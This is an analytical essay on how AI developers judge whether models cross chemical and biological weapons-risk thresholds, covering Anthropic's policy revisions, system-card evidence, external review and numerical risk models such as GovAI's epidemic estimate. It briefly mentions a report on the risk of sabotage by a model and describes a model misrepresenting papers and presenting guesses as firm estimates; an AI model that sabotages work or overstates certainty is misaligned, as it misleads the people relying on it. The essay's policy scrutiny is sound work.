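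Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. A developer that adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure the model could do this would not add them, while a developer that omits safeguards only when it is 95% sure the model could not do this would add them. The two rules lead to opposite decisions whenever the estimated chance is between 5% and 95%.

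Which rule is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected does 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, restrictions are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A pandemic could do enough harm to make the ratio much higher, which favours restricting a model unless danger can be ruled out. But restrictions also hinder medical research, and a developer that restricts every model it can't prove harmless may end up restricting nearly every capable one.

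In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a demanding standard for ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold. It began to require an affirmative case that the model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic had previously used tests specified in advance, but it came to think these might miss new risks or be too cautious. It also said that nobody could yet predict confidently how large the safety margin should be.

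When a model fails a test, the result can rule out an ability only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker would to draw it out. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought this was unlikely to have seriously understated the models' abilities. But careless testing makes a model look safer, so a developer that relies on tests to rule out an ability has to show that they were thorough.

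### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice, though it had not shown that the model would do so. Opus 4 was the first model to receive these protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which cover both misuse and theft of the model. Its *System card* (2025) covers ten kinds of evaluation, including planning trials, virology questions and expert testing. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and its assessment of Claude Opus 4.1 later that year still included a section of "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations".

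OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, the company treated the system as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

It is still hard to tell whether the precautions were necessary. Active Site's laboratory trial used leading models from the same period but did not establish how much the models helped novices. A developer that had waited for the results would therefore not have had a clear answer either.

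OpenAI first treated a single product as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, and it now does this routinely. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High, including a lower-cost one. OpenAI gave the same rating to updated versions of two of them in August. The rating is a decision about safeguards, so readers can't infer from it whether OpenAI has shown that a model helps novices or has only failed to rule that out. OpenAI also rates each area of risk separately, so the Critical rating it gave a later model, GPT-6 Astra, for cybersecurity doesn't mean that Astra reached Critical in biology.

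### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic reached different verdicts on two biological thresholds. Mythos 5.1 is the version for vetted users. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same model with stricter safeguards.

Anthropic spent little effort deciding whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, because it already treated weaker models as having crossed it and had the matching safeguards in place. The company says in its summary that it judges Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities, but in the main text it says that this is difficult to tell with full confidence and that, to be conservative, it has treated earlier models as having them. The main text reflects the evidence more accurately, since the verdict is largely a precaution carried over from earlier models.

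CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, required a fuller argument. Anthropic began with automated tests and had already chosen the score on each that would count as notable.

| Automated test | Relevant to | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Test on the screening of DNA orders | CB-1 | Full marks on all ten targets | Full marks on one |
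| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above three quarters of 57 skilled people; a second mark, above the best of them | First mark passed |
| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model, using reasoning alone | Passed |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched top performers in the US labour market on the RNA test. But it regards both CB-2 tests as necessary, not sufficient. A model that could replace a leading weapons specialist should be able to do such tasks, but so can many models that could not replace one.

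The RNA test may also understate what the model can do. In a second version, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight scored reports from an earlier model's attempts, twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and up to 24 hours instead of two. The model's results improved on every measure. A well-funded team's working conditions would probably be closer to these than to a single two-hour attempt.

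The main evidence for the verdict came from experts, who developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert.

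The top score closely matches the wording of CB-2, so it is relevant evidence that no one gave it. But the chemists' ratings range from useless to expert-level, which suggests that the result depends a lot on who took part and how they used the model. If eight randomly chosen experts had rated the model and none had given it the top score, up to about 31% of all such experts might still have done so, at the 95% confidence level.

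In another, less reassuring exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

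Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This finding is closely relevant to CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce expertise. However, the task was defensive, the specialists weren't necessarily among the few hundred best in the world, and nobody had to make the plan work. The participants may also have supplied the innovation. The exercise shows that a model can replace some specialist knowledge in a written plan, but not that it can replace a leading specialist throughout a weapons project.

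Anthropic cited four weaknesses in concluding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The model rarely had new ideas, and it tended to accept a user's plan and underestimate the obstacles. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers. It also presented guesses as firm estimates and ignored practical limits such as laboratory space. People who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its mistakes, so attackers without that expertise would be the least able to use the model in place of a specialist.

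Anthropic says it holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects its weaknesses were worse than the final model's. This would bias the result towards "not crossed". Better prompts and supporting software also reduced some weaknesses, but the lack of new ideas and the gaps in knowledge remained.

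### What happens when models pass the tests

Some tests check for a skill that is necessary but not sufficient for a dangerous ability. Failing such a test can rule out the dangerous ability, but passing it doesn't show that the model has it. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, which then become less informative. Assessors call such tests saturated.

Small differences in scores are of little use. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing their ranking even though the models were the same. Both score far above the experts' average, and Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. It also plans to drop the test on DNA orders because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

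A developer whose tests have saturated can write harder ones, ask experts, or assume the model has crossed the threshold. Harder tests take time to write and may quickly saturate too. Expert judgement is slow and subjective. Assuming the model has crossed the threshold is the simplest choice if the next set of safeguards is ready, as it was for CB-1, but much less attractive if those safeguards would be expensive or don't exist yet.

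The same problem has arisen with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Recent models beat the best human scores on many of the company's automated tests, so it didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. In February 2026, Anthropic had already said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to avoid relying on those assessments alone. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process for assessing new models was "breaking down".

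Strong evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is hard to obtain when the threshold is hard to measure. The news site gentic.news argues that this creates a bias towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels that would require action on weaker evidence. Google DeepMind's tracked level has a similar role. The bias is a problem only if the developer has to prove that a model has crossed the threshold, since poor measurement would favour caution if the developer had to prove that it hasn't.

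### How Anthropic revised CB-2

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy. The table compares the original threshold, from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), with the current one, from version 3.4.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Likely effect on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "Significantly help" threat actors | Functionally substitute for scarce human expertise | Harder |
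| Attackers | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Unclear |
| Work involved | Create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | The whole process from design to deployment, including testing where relevant | Harder |
| Severity | Damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
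| Comparison | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Clearer |

Anthropic says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic described the change in the system card as a clarification and not a substantive revision.

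This description has some merit. In version 3.0, the threshold's heading already referred to novel weapons, but the text beneath it didn't explain what made a weapon novel or why AI would matter. "Significantly help" was also very broad. The biologists said Mythos 5.1 saves an expert meaningful time, and a model that does this could arguably meet that standard, as could many good research assistants. Anthropic also made one part of the threshold stricter on itself by lowering the severity required to meet it.

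Even so, a model could easily help a team without being able to replace its missing specialist. Mythos 5 seems to be an example. In June 2026, about two weeks after the change, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

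The June statement comes very close to the old wording about help, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. That threshold also required potential damage far beyond COVID-19, and the statement doesn't cover the scale of the harm. Still, to conclude under the old wording that the model had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue mainly about severity, whereas under the new wording it could reach that conclusion even while accepting that the help was significant.

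The burden of proof had also changed. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required the company to make the case that a model was far from a threshold, which would be hard to do when the verdict was "much less clear". Under the current policy, the company discusses whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, also notes that version 3 of the policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall risk.

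Anthropic has changed other thresholds too. In 2024 it concluded that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help didn't require ASL-3, so it turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further evaluation. In July 2026 it specified that a model would not cross the automated-research threshold if AI merely kept overall progress from slowing. Each change has a plausible reason, and developers learn more about a threat as models get closer to posing it. But a company that can redefine a threshold shortly before it assesses a new model can avoid concluding that the model crossed it, even if the evidence hasn't changed.

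Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version. It could go further by assessing the next model under both the old and the new wording, so that readers would know whether the revision changed the conclusion.

The revision had less practical effect than it might have, because Anthropic expanded its biological safeguards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 anyway. That is the first measure Anthropic plans in its policy for a model that crosses CB-2. But a finding that the models had crossed the threshold would also have committed Anthropic to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations for detection and response with policymakers. Anthropic also advises the whole industry to protect models much more strongly against theft at CB-2, although it doesn't promise to follow that advice unilaterally.

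### A rule for statistical uncertainty

Developers can keep a threshold from moving by fixing the rule before they know the results. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights propose such a rule in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They tested it on an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts marked the plans without knowing who had used the model.

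The biology participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group worked without the model. Another used it from the start, so the team could measure how much it helped people create a plan. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, which measured how much it helped them improve an existing plan.

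The main criterion, "material uplift", requires the gain in a mark to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of marks compared, and to be at least 10% of the mark's range. The gain must meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones. Gupta and colleagues report uplift overall only if the model also meets three other criteria, which cover expert-level instruction, practical guidance and the estimated chance that the plans would succeed.

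It makes sense to require both statistical significance and a minimum effect size, because a large study can detect a trivial gain and a small study can produce a big one by chance. The correction also reduces false alarms. Without it, at least one of 20 unrelated marks would appear significant about 64% of the time, even if there were no real effect.

But the rule puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is dangerous. In biology, 49 participants used the model from the start and 90 worked without it on the first day. Suppose marks run from 0 to 100 with a typical spread (a standard deviation) of 20 points, so a material gain is ten points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about seven points on either side of the measured gain. The table compares a developer that must show a material gain with one that must rule it out.

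| Measured gain | 95% interval | Must show a material gain | Must rule one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −6 to 8 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 6 points | −1 to 13 | Not crossed | Treated as crossed |
| 18 points | 11 to 25 | Crossed | Treated as crossed |

In the middle row, the study has neither found a material gain nor ruled one out. The correction makes a positive finding even harder to reach. With 20 marks, a gain must be nearly 11 points to be significant, so even a measured gain of exactly ten points would not qualify.

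Requiring a model to meet every criterion has a similar effect. A model that gave material uplift and had an 80% chance of meeting each of four independent criteria would meet all four only 41% of the time, yet an attacker needs only one kind of help. In at least one of the four areas, the model's effects on new and revised plans were significant but went in opposite directions, so a model might be very useful for starting a plan and still fail the test.

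Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, although experts rated 19% of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction. Only the radiological results met every criterion. Amazon then added safeguards in that area, and results from a repeat test no longer exceeded the limits. The biological result is useful evidence against a large effect on written plans, but it doesn't alone rule out a smaller effect that might matter.

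Rules fixed in advance also become outdated. Gupta and colleagues expect that assessors will have to recalibrate the limits as models improve, and Anthropic gave up its prespecified tests partly because they might miss new risks. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the rule before each study starts and explain any change before the next one.

### Who checks the verdict

Outsiders contribute much of the evidence in a system card, but the developer draws the conclusion. For Mythos 5.1, outside organisations designed several tests, marked the RNA results and ran the crop-disease exercise. METR ran external tests on automated AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic reported no comparable outside assessment for CB-2, where the decision depended much more on judgement.

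Anthropic's rules for external review cover its risk reports, which appear every three to six months, but not the system cards that accompany new models. At least one reviewer must see each part of the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company and must be approved by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic calls the process an experiment because no established organisations do this kind of work.

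A full review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Crossing CB-2 alone would not trigger one, although the Trust can request a review of any report. Anthropic sometimes does more than the minimum, as it did when SecureBio reviewed the February 2026 report. Anthropic makes the final decision on a risk report, whatever the reviewers conclude.

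Government institutes have expertise and access to secret information that most reviewers lack. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation took part in expert testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But neither it nor its British counterpart decides whether a model has crossed a company's threshold.

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in autumn 2026, might eventually provide a more independent check on companies' threshold decisions, but its work on preventing misuse may not include reviewing them. If OpenAI and Anthropic contribute everything they have committed, they will supply two thirds of the lab's announced funding. The lab would then need firm guarantees of independence before its assessment of either company's models could count as an outside opinion.

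## Can the added risk be expressed as a number?

A developer can decide that a model has crossed a threshold without estimating how many more deaths to expect. Researchers who do try to estimate this usually multiply four quantities:

expected deaths per year = people with intent × share able to succeed × yearly chance of an attempt × deaths per successful attack

Suppose 1,000 people in the world would like to cause an epidemic, 0.1% of them could do it, and each person who could has a 1% chance of trying in any year. That gives an average of 0.01 attacks a year. If each attack kills 50,000 people, the expected toll is 500 deaths a year. The table shows what happens if two of these guesses are wrong by a factor of ten.

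| | Share able | Yearly chance of an attempt | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guesses ten times too high | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Both guesses right | 0.1% | 1% | 500 |
| Both guesses ten times too low | 1% | 10% | 50,000 |

If an assessor multiplies two guesses, tenfold errors in the same direction change the answer a hundredfold. Independent errors often partly cancel. If each guess has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth and the errors are independent, the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 26, under the usual statistical assumptions. But an assessor who overrates novices' skill may also overrate their determination, and then the errors compound.

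### GovAI's estimate

Righetti's report for GovAI is the most detailed public attempt to put numbers into such a model. Its scenario assumes that a three-month randomised trial shows AI enabling an additional ten in every 100 people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a known virus in a laboratory. It also assumes that AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of judges scores 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's early planning trial.

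The estimate covers only attacks by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who don't act for a terrorist organisation or a state. It counts only contagious epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI has more room to change what they can do.

His model has six factors. The table shows the four that differ between groups of people, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes a factor's value.

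| Factor | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million able people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

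The other two factors are the same for everyone. Righetti assumes that a release has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

Each number is the centre of a wide range, so Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

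| | Without the AI scenario (90% range) | With it (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per death, a value the US government uses in cost-benefit analysis, this comes to roughly $100 billion. In a second scenario, AI also helps find a more dangerous virus, and the expected toll rises to 52,000 deaths a year. These figures leave out any new safeguards.

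An expected toll of 14,000 deaths a year is an average. On these numbers, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, and the remaining year might bring millions of deaths.

The death figures are also medians of the simulated results, so half the simulations gave a higher toll. Because a few gave very high tolls, the average is well above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, which is common when uncertain numbers are multiplied together, the averages would be about 8,000 deaths a year without the scenario and nearly 60,000 with it. A government that weighs costs against benefits would normally want the average.

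### Where the inputs come from

Righetti combines historical cases, structured estimates from specialists (expert elicitation), and similar events with better records (reference classes). The quality of the evidence varies a lot between factors.

The number of people is the most solid input. He estimates it by scaling up US statistics on degrees and wealth to the whole world.

The share able to make a virus is far less certain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. In a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, estimates spanned several orders of magnitude. They also depended on how long people keep trying. Of the attackers who put in one month of work, he estimates that 32% would last three months and 8% a year. He based this on terrorist plots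 and surveys, and checked it against records of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

The median forecasts imply that 85% of science graduates' successes come from those who work for at least six months. To make a big difference, an AI system would have to help the much larger number who give up sooner.

The reference classes for the obstacles outside the laboratory range from plots to assassinate US presidents, where two of 32 injured or killed the target, to elaborate heists, where 18 of 23 succeeded. People who can make a virus are probably more competent than the average plotter, so Righetti raised his estimate for them. But he gives the new figure as 50% in the text, 33% in one table and 26% in others, and his summary tables label this success rate as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Using 50% for everyone except the PhDs would raise the epidemic risk in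 the AI scenario from about 1.1% to 2% a year.

There is even less evidence about attempts. A review of past cases found about two in 30 years in which someone with a science degree might have tried to cause an epidemic if it had been possible. With only two events, the standard 95% interval for the underlying rate spans a factor of 30, even if both cases are comparable. Some specialists told Righetti that attempts involving one toxin in the United States were over 30 times as common as published incidents suggest. Survey respondents gave much higher rates than he did, and he used their answers only as an upper bound because some seemed unreasonable to him.

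He multiplies three rough guesses (40%, 50% and 80%) to get a 16% chance that a release starts an epidemic, then rounds it to 20%. He withholds much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check a number that affects every result.

The figure of 2.5 million deaths comes from natural epidemics, which are well documented but vary widely in death toll. Most of the sources compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out events that kill over 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

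### What drives the increase

Multiplying the central inputs directly gives a risk of 0.16% a year without the scenario and 1.13% with it, nearly the same as the simulation. This makes it possible to introduce the scenario's changes one at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
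| PhDs' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Everyone else's success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Willingness to try doubles among everyone except PhDs | 1.13% |

A trial would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the increase. The other changes are Righetti's judgements about what would accompany it. They are plausible, since a system that helps graduates would probably help other people too, and an easier project might attract more attackers. But a developer that ran the trial and found the ten-point rise would have evidence that the risk had tripled, and would need further assumptions to conclude that it had risen sevenfold.

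The order of the changes also matters. Doubling people's willingness first would add only about 0.04 percentage points, because so few of them could succeed. Righetti found a similar interaction when he varied the inputs for science graduates. The expected toll stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when he raised only their laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to one attempt per million people. It exceeded 100,000 when he raised both.

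AI models from mid-2025 probably had a smaller effect than Righetti's scenario assumes. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for AI's effect was about seven percentage points, below the ten in the scenario. But the trial was shorter than the scenario and involved different tasks, so its result isn't conclusive even for those models.

### How well do the reviewers agree?

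Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and made their own estimates with the same model. Their median estimates were a 0.1% annual chance of an epidemic and 2,000 expected deaths without the scenario, and 0.6% and 8,000 with it. Righetti says these mostly match his own figures.

The totals match fairly well, given the uncertainty, but the reviewers' medians imply 6,000 added deaths a year, half his number. Among the six experts alone, the median rose by only 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000. Decisions about AI depend on the increase, so this disagreement matters more than the similar totals. The reviewers had read his reasoning and numbers before giving theirs, which probably moved their estimates closer to his.

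Righetti's summary on GovAI's website gives another set of figures: a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. The differences between versions are small compared with the ranges, but anyone quoting "the GovAI estimate" should specify which version they mean.

### Asking for the risk directly

An assessor can also skip the multiplication and ask people for the final probability. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. Their answers also fed into the GovAI model, so the two estimates are not independent. The table shows the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the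 efficacy of safeguards*.

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No particular AI ability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are forecast to remove about 90% of the increase in the last case. They combine protection against misuse of AI models with a legal duty on makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The forecast is for the combined safeguards, so AI companies can't claim the full reduction for their own measures. It is also an opinion about safeguards that nobody had tested in this scenario.

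The experts gave a higher risk to the second row, where a model does well on a written test, than to the third, where half of all non-experts can make a virus. This is odd, because a model that does well on a written test might not help anyone in a laboratory. The gap is small and may be noise, or the experts may have taken a high score as a sign of much broader abilities. In either case, the numbers are a poor guide to how much each ability matters.

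Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. If people had stuck to the conditional forecast, their estimates should have risen towards 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, before the results of Active Site's trial, the median was still 0.3%. The group and the exact wording were different, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that people may not stick to forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that" once AI can do it.

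Those 77 forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. After the trial, 65 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range also narrowed, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's result, so they may have converged without becoming more accurate.

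Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical repeats of the trial. If 25% of AI users and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, the median forecast would be 0.7%. A gain of 20 percentage points in the laboratory would then add about 0.4 points of risk, whereas in Righetti's model a gain of ten points adds 0.9 points, given his other assumptions. The forecasters had reasons to expect a smaller effect, because they considered only epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage and may have assumed that safeguards would improve. Their total also includes laboratory accidents, which AI help for novices would hardly affect.

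A risk estimate can depend as much on who makes the forecast as on the question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses earlier forecasts of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population. For the years up to 2030, the superforecasters' estimates imply an annual risk of 0.04%, while the subject experts' imply 0.18%, more than four times as high. This gap exists before considering the effect of any particular AI model.

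### From a model's answers to casualties

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a way to estimate casualties from what a model writes. The method prompts a model for instructions, splits the answer into steps and gives each step a probability of success. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same weapon, gives the MOCET score, which is the expected casualties per incident. A second score multiplies this by 30, the paper's count of mass murders in the United States in 2017, to get expected casualties per year.

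Kim and Potluri applied the method to a small open-weight model with weakened safeguards. They also asked two people with PhD-level training to estimate how likely the instructions were to work. In the last column, these two people's estimates replace the automatic one.

| | Automatic chance of success | Score per incident | Score per year | Human estimate of success | Yearly score with the human estimate |
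|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve agent | 0.82% | 18.9 | 568 | 0.5% | about 350 |
| A biological agent | 1.18% | 0.58 | 17.5 | 16.5% | about 250 |

The nerve agent is about 32 times as dangerous as the biological one according to the automatic scores, but 1.4 times as dangerous according to the human estimates. Kim and Potluri consider the comparison a partial validation of the method, but the two estimates for the biological agent differ by a factor of 14.

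The weakest part of the method is how it estimates the chance of success. For each instruction, the program finds the 20 examination questions and answers with the most similar wording and uses past accuracy on them. Kim and Potluri checked that this predicts whether answers to academic questions are correct, but not whether it predicts success in a laboratory, where a person can fail to carry out a correct instruction. Like the five-step chain discussed earlier, the method also treats each step as independent.

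They argue that the score is robust because deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities change it by only about 1%. This applies when the errors average out, with some probabilities too high and others too low. If every probability in a ten-step answer were 10% too high, the result would be about 2.6 times the correct value (1.1¹⁰).

The nerve agent's average of 2,315 casualties, most of them injuries, comes from five attacks. Those attacks killed at least 1,875 people, but Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo killed only 13, so most of the deaths came from much larger attacks. A beginner following a chatbot would probably not cause harm on that scale. The method also uses a fixed average for the harm per attack, so it cannot represent an agent that spreads.

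The yearly score depends on an even weaker assumption, that people attempt an attack with the chosen weapon 30 times a year in the United States alone, as if every mass murderer switched to it. Kim and Potluri's own table lists five attacks with the nerve agent since 1975.

The score also lacks a baseline. It estimates what might happen if someone followed the model's instructions, but not what the same person could do with a search engine, so it doesn't measure added risk. The formula multiplies positive numbers, so it will give almost any instructions a score above zero, including useless ones. Yet Kim and Potluri conclude from their non-zero scores that open-source models can meaningfully lower barriers.

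They advise readers to treat the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and say it is more reliable for comparing safety measures, which is a better use. If the same questions produced much lower scores after a developer changed a filter, the change probably had some effect. The assumptions don't justify reading the score as a number of casualties.

### Are uncertain numbers worth having?

People will judge the size of the risk even without numbers, which is a good reason to use them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) says that media reports about AI and biology, often featuring the heads of companies and think tanks, influenced public debate and then policy. Somebody who calls the risk "serious" has made assumptions about attackers, skills and death tolls, but readers can't see them. Righetti lists his in a table, so readers can see that nearly half of his estimated increase comes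 from doubling people's willingness to try. Two people who disagree about the total can also identify the input they disagree about, and perhaps collect evidence on it.

Numbers also make it possible to compare a safeguard's benefits with its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of the harm in the GovAI scenario, a benefit worth about $10 billion. The safeguard would be worth having even if the estimate of harm were five times too high, but not if it were 100 times too high. The decision therefore requires only some confidence that the estimate is right to within a factor of ten. Righetti argues for targeted safeguards on these grounds, since tens of thousands of expected deaths a year are grave but have to be weighed against other public health priorities.

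There are almost no past events to check the estimates against. If the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.15%, a decade would pass without one 98.5% of the time. At 1.05%, that would still happen 90% of the time, so ten years without an epidemic would hardly show which estimate was right. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also estimates a baseline risk and then the change due to AI. This approach seems more promising for hacking, because attacks are frequent enough for researchers to correct a bad baseline.

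Expert judgement can't fully replace the missing record. In a survey published in 2005, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, but no outcome could prove a single 50% forecast wrong. Righetti also points to researchers who reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism from similar models.

A model also covers only the threats that somebody thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers the compound Poisson process, a method from insurance in which harmful events happen at random and each causes a random loss. Insurers can estimate the rate and the losses from past claims, but for AI, somebody must first imagine the events. Righetti's estimate leaves out larger groups, states and weapons that don't spread, so he suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk. That is reasonable if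 his inputs are right, but if they are too high, the estimate could exceed the total risk despite these omissions.

The multiplication also doesn't account for how attackers adapt. If a safeguard stops 1,000 people on one chatbot but half of them move to another model, it would prevent only 500 attempts, and its benefit in the earlier example would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. Some might instead switch to a simpler weapon, in which case the biological risk would fall by the full amount but total deaths from terrorism would not. A table of fixed inputs can include such reactions only if the assessor guesses them in advance.

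These objections seem decisive against using a single figure as a threshold, such as a rule that a developer may release a model if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points of annual risk. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 12.75%, so two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model meets that rule. The objections are much weaker against publishing the range with its inputs. The second decimal place in 1.05% is false precision, but others can use and dispute an estimate of "roughly one in 100 a year, and possibly ten times higher or lower".

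## How much do safeguards reduce the risk that is counted?

Righetti's figures for the AI scenario leave out new safeguards, but developers release their most capable models with safeguards. They then accept the residual risk, which is the risk the safeguards don't remove.

A developer can argue for releasing a model by claiming either that it wouldn't help an attacker enough to matter even without safeguards, or that it would, but the safeguards stop enough of the misuse. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses the first argument for novel weapons (CB-2) and the second for known ones (CB-1).

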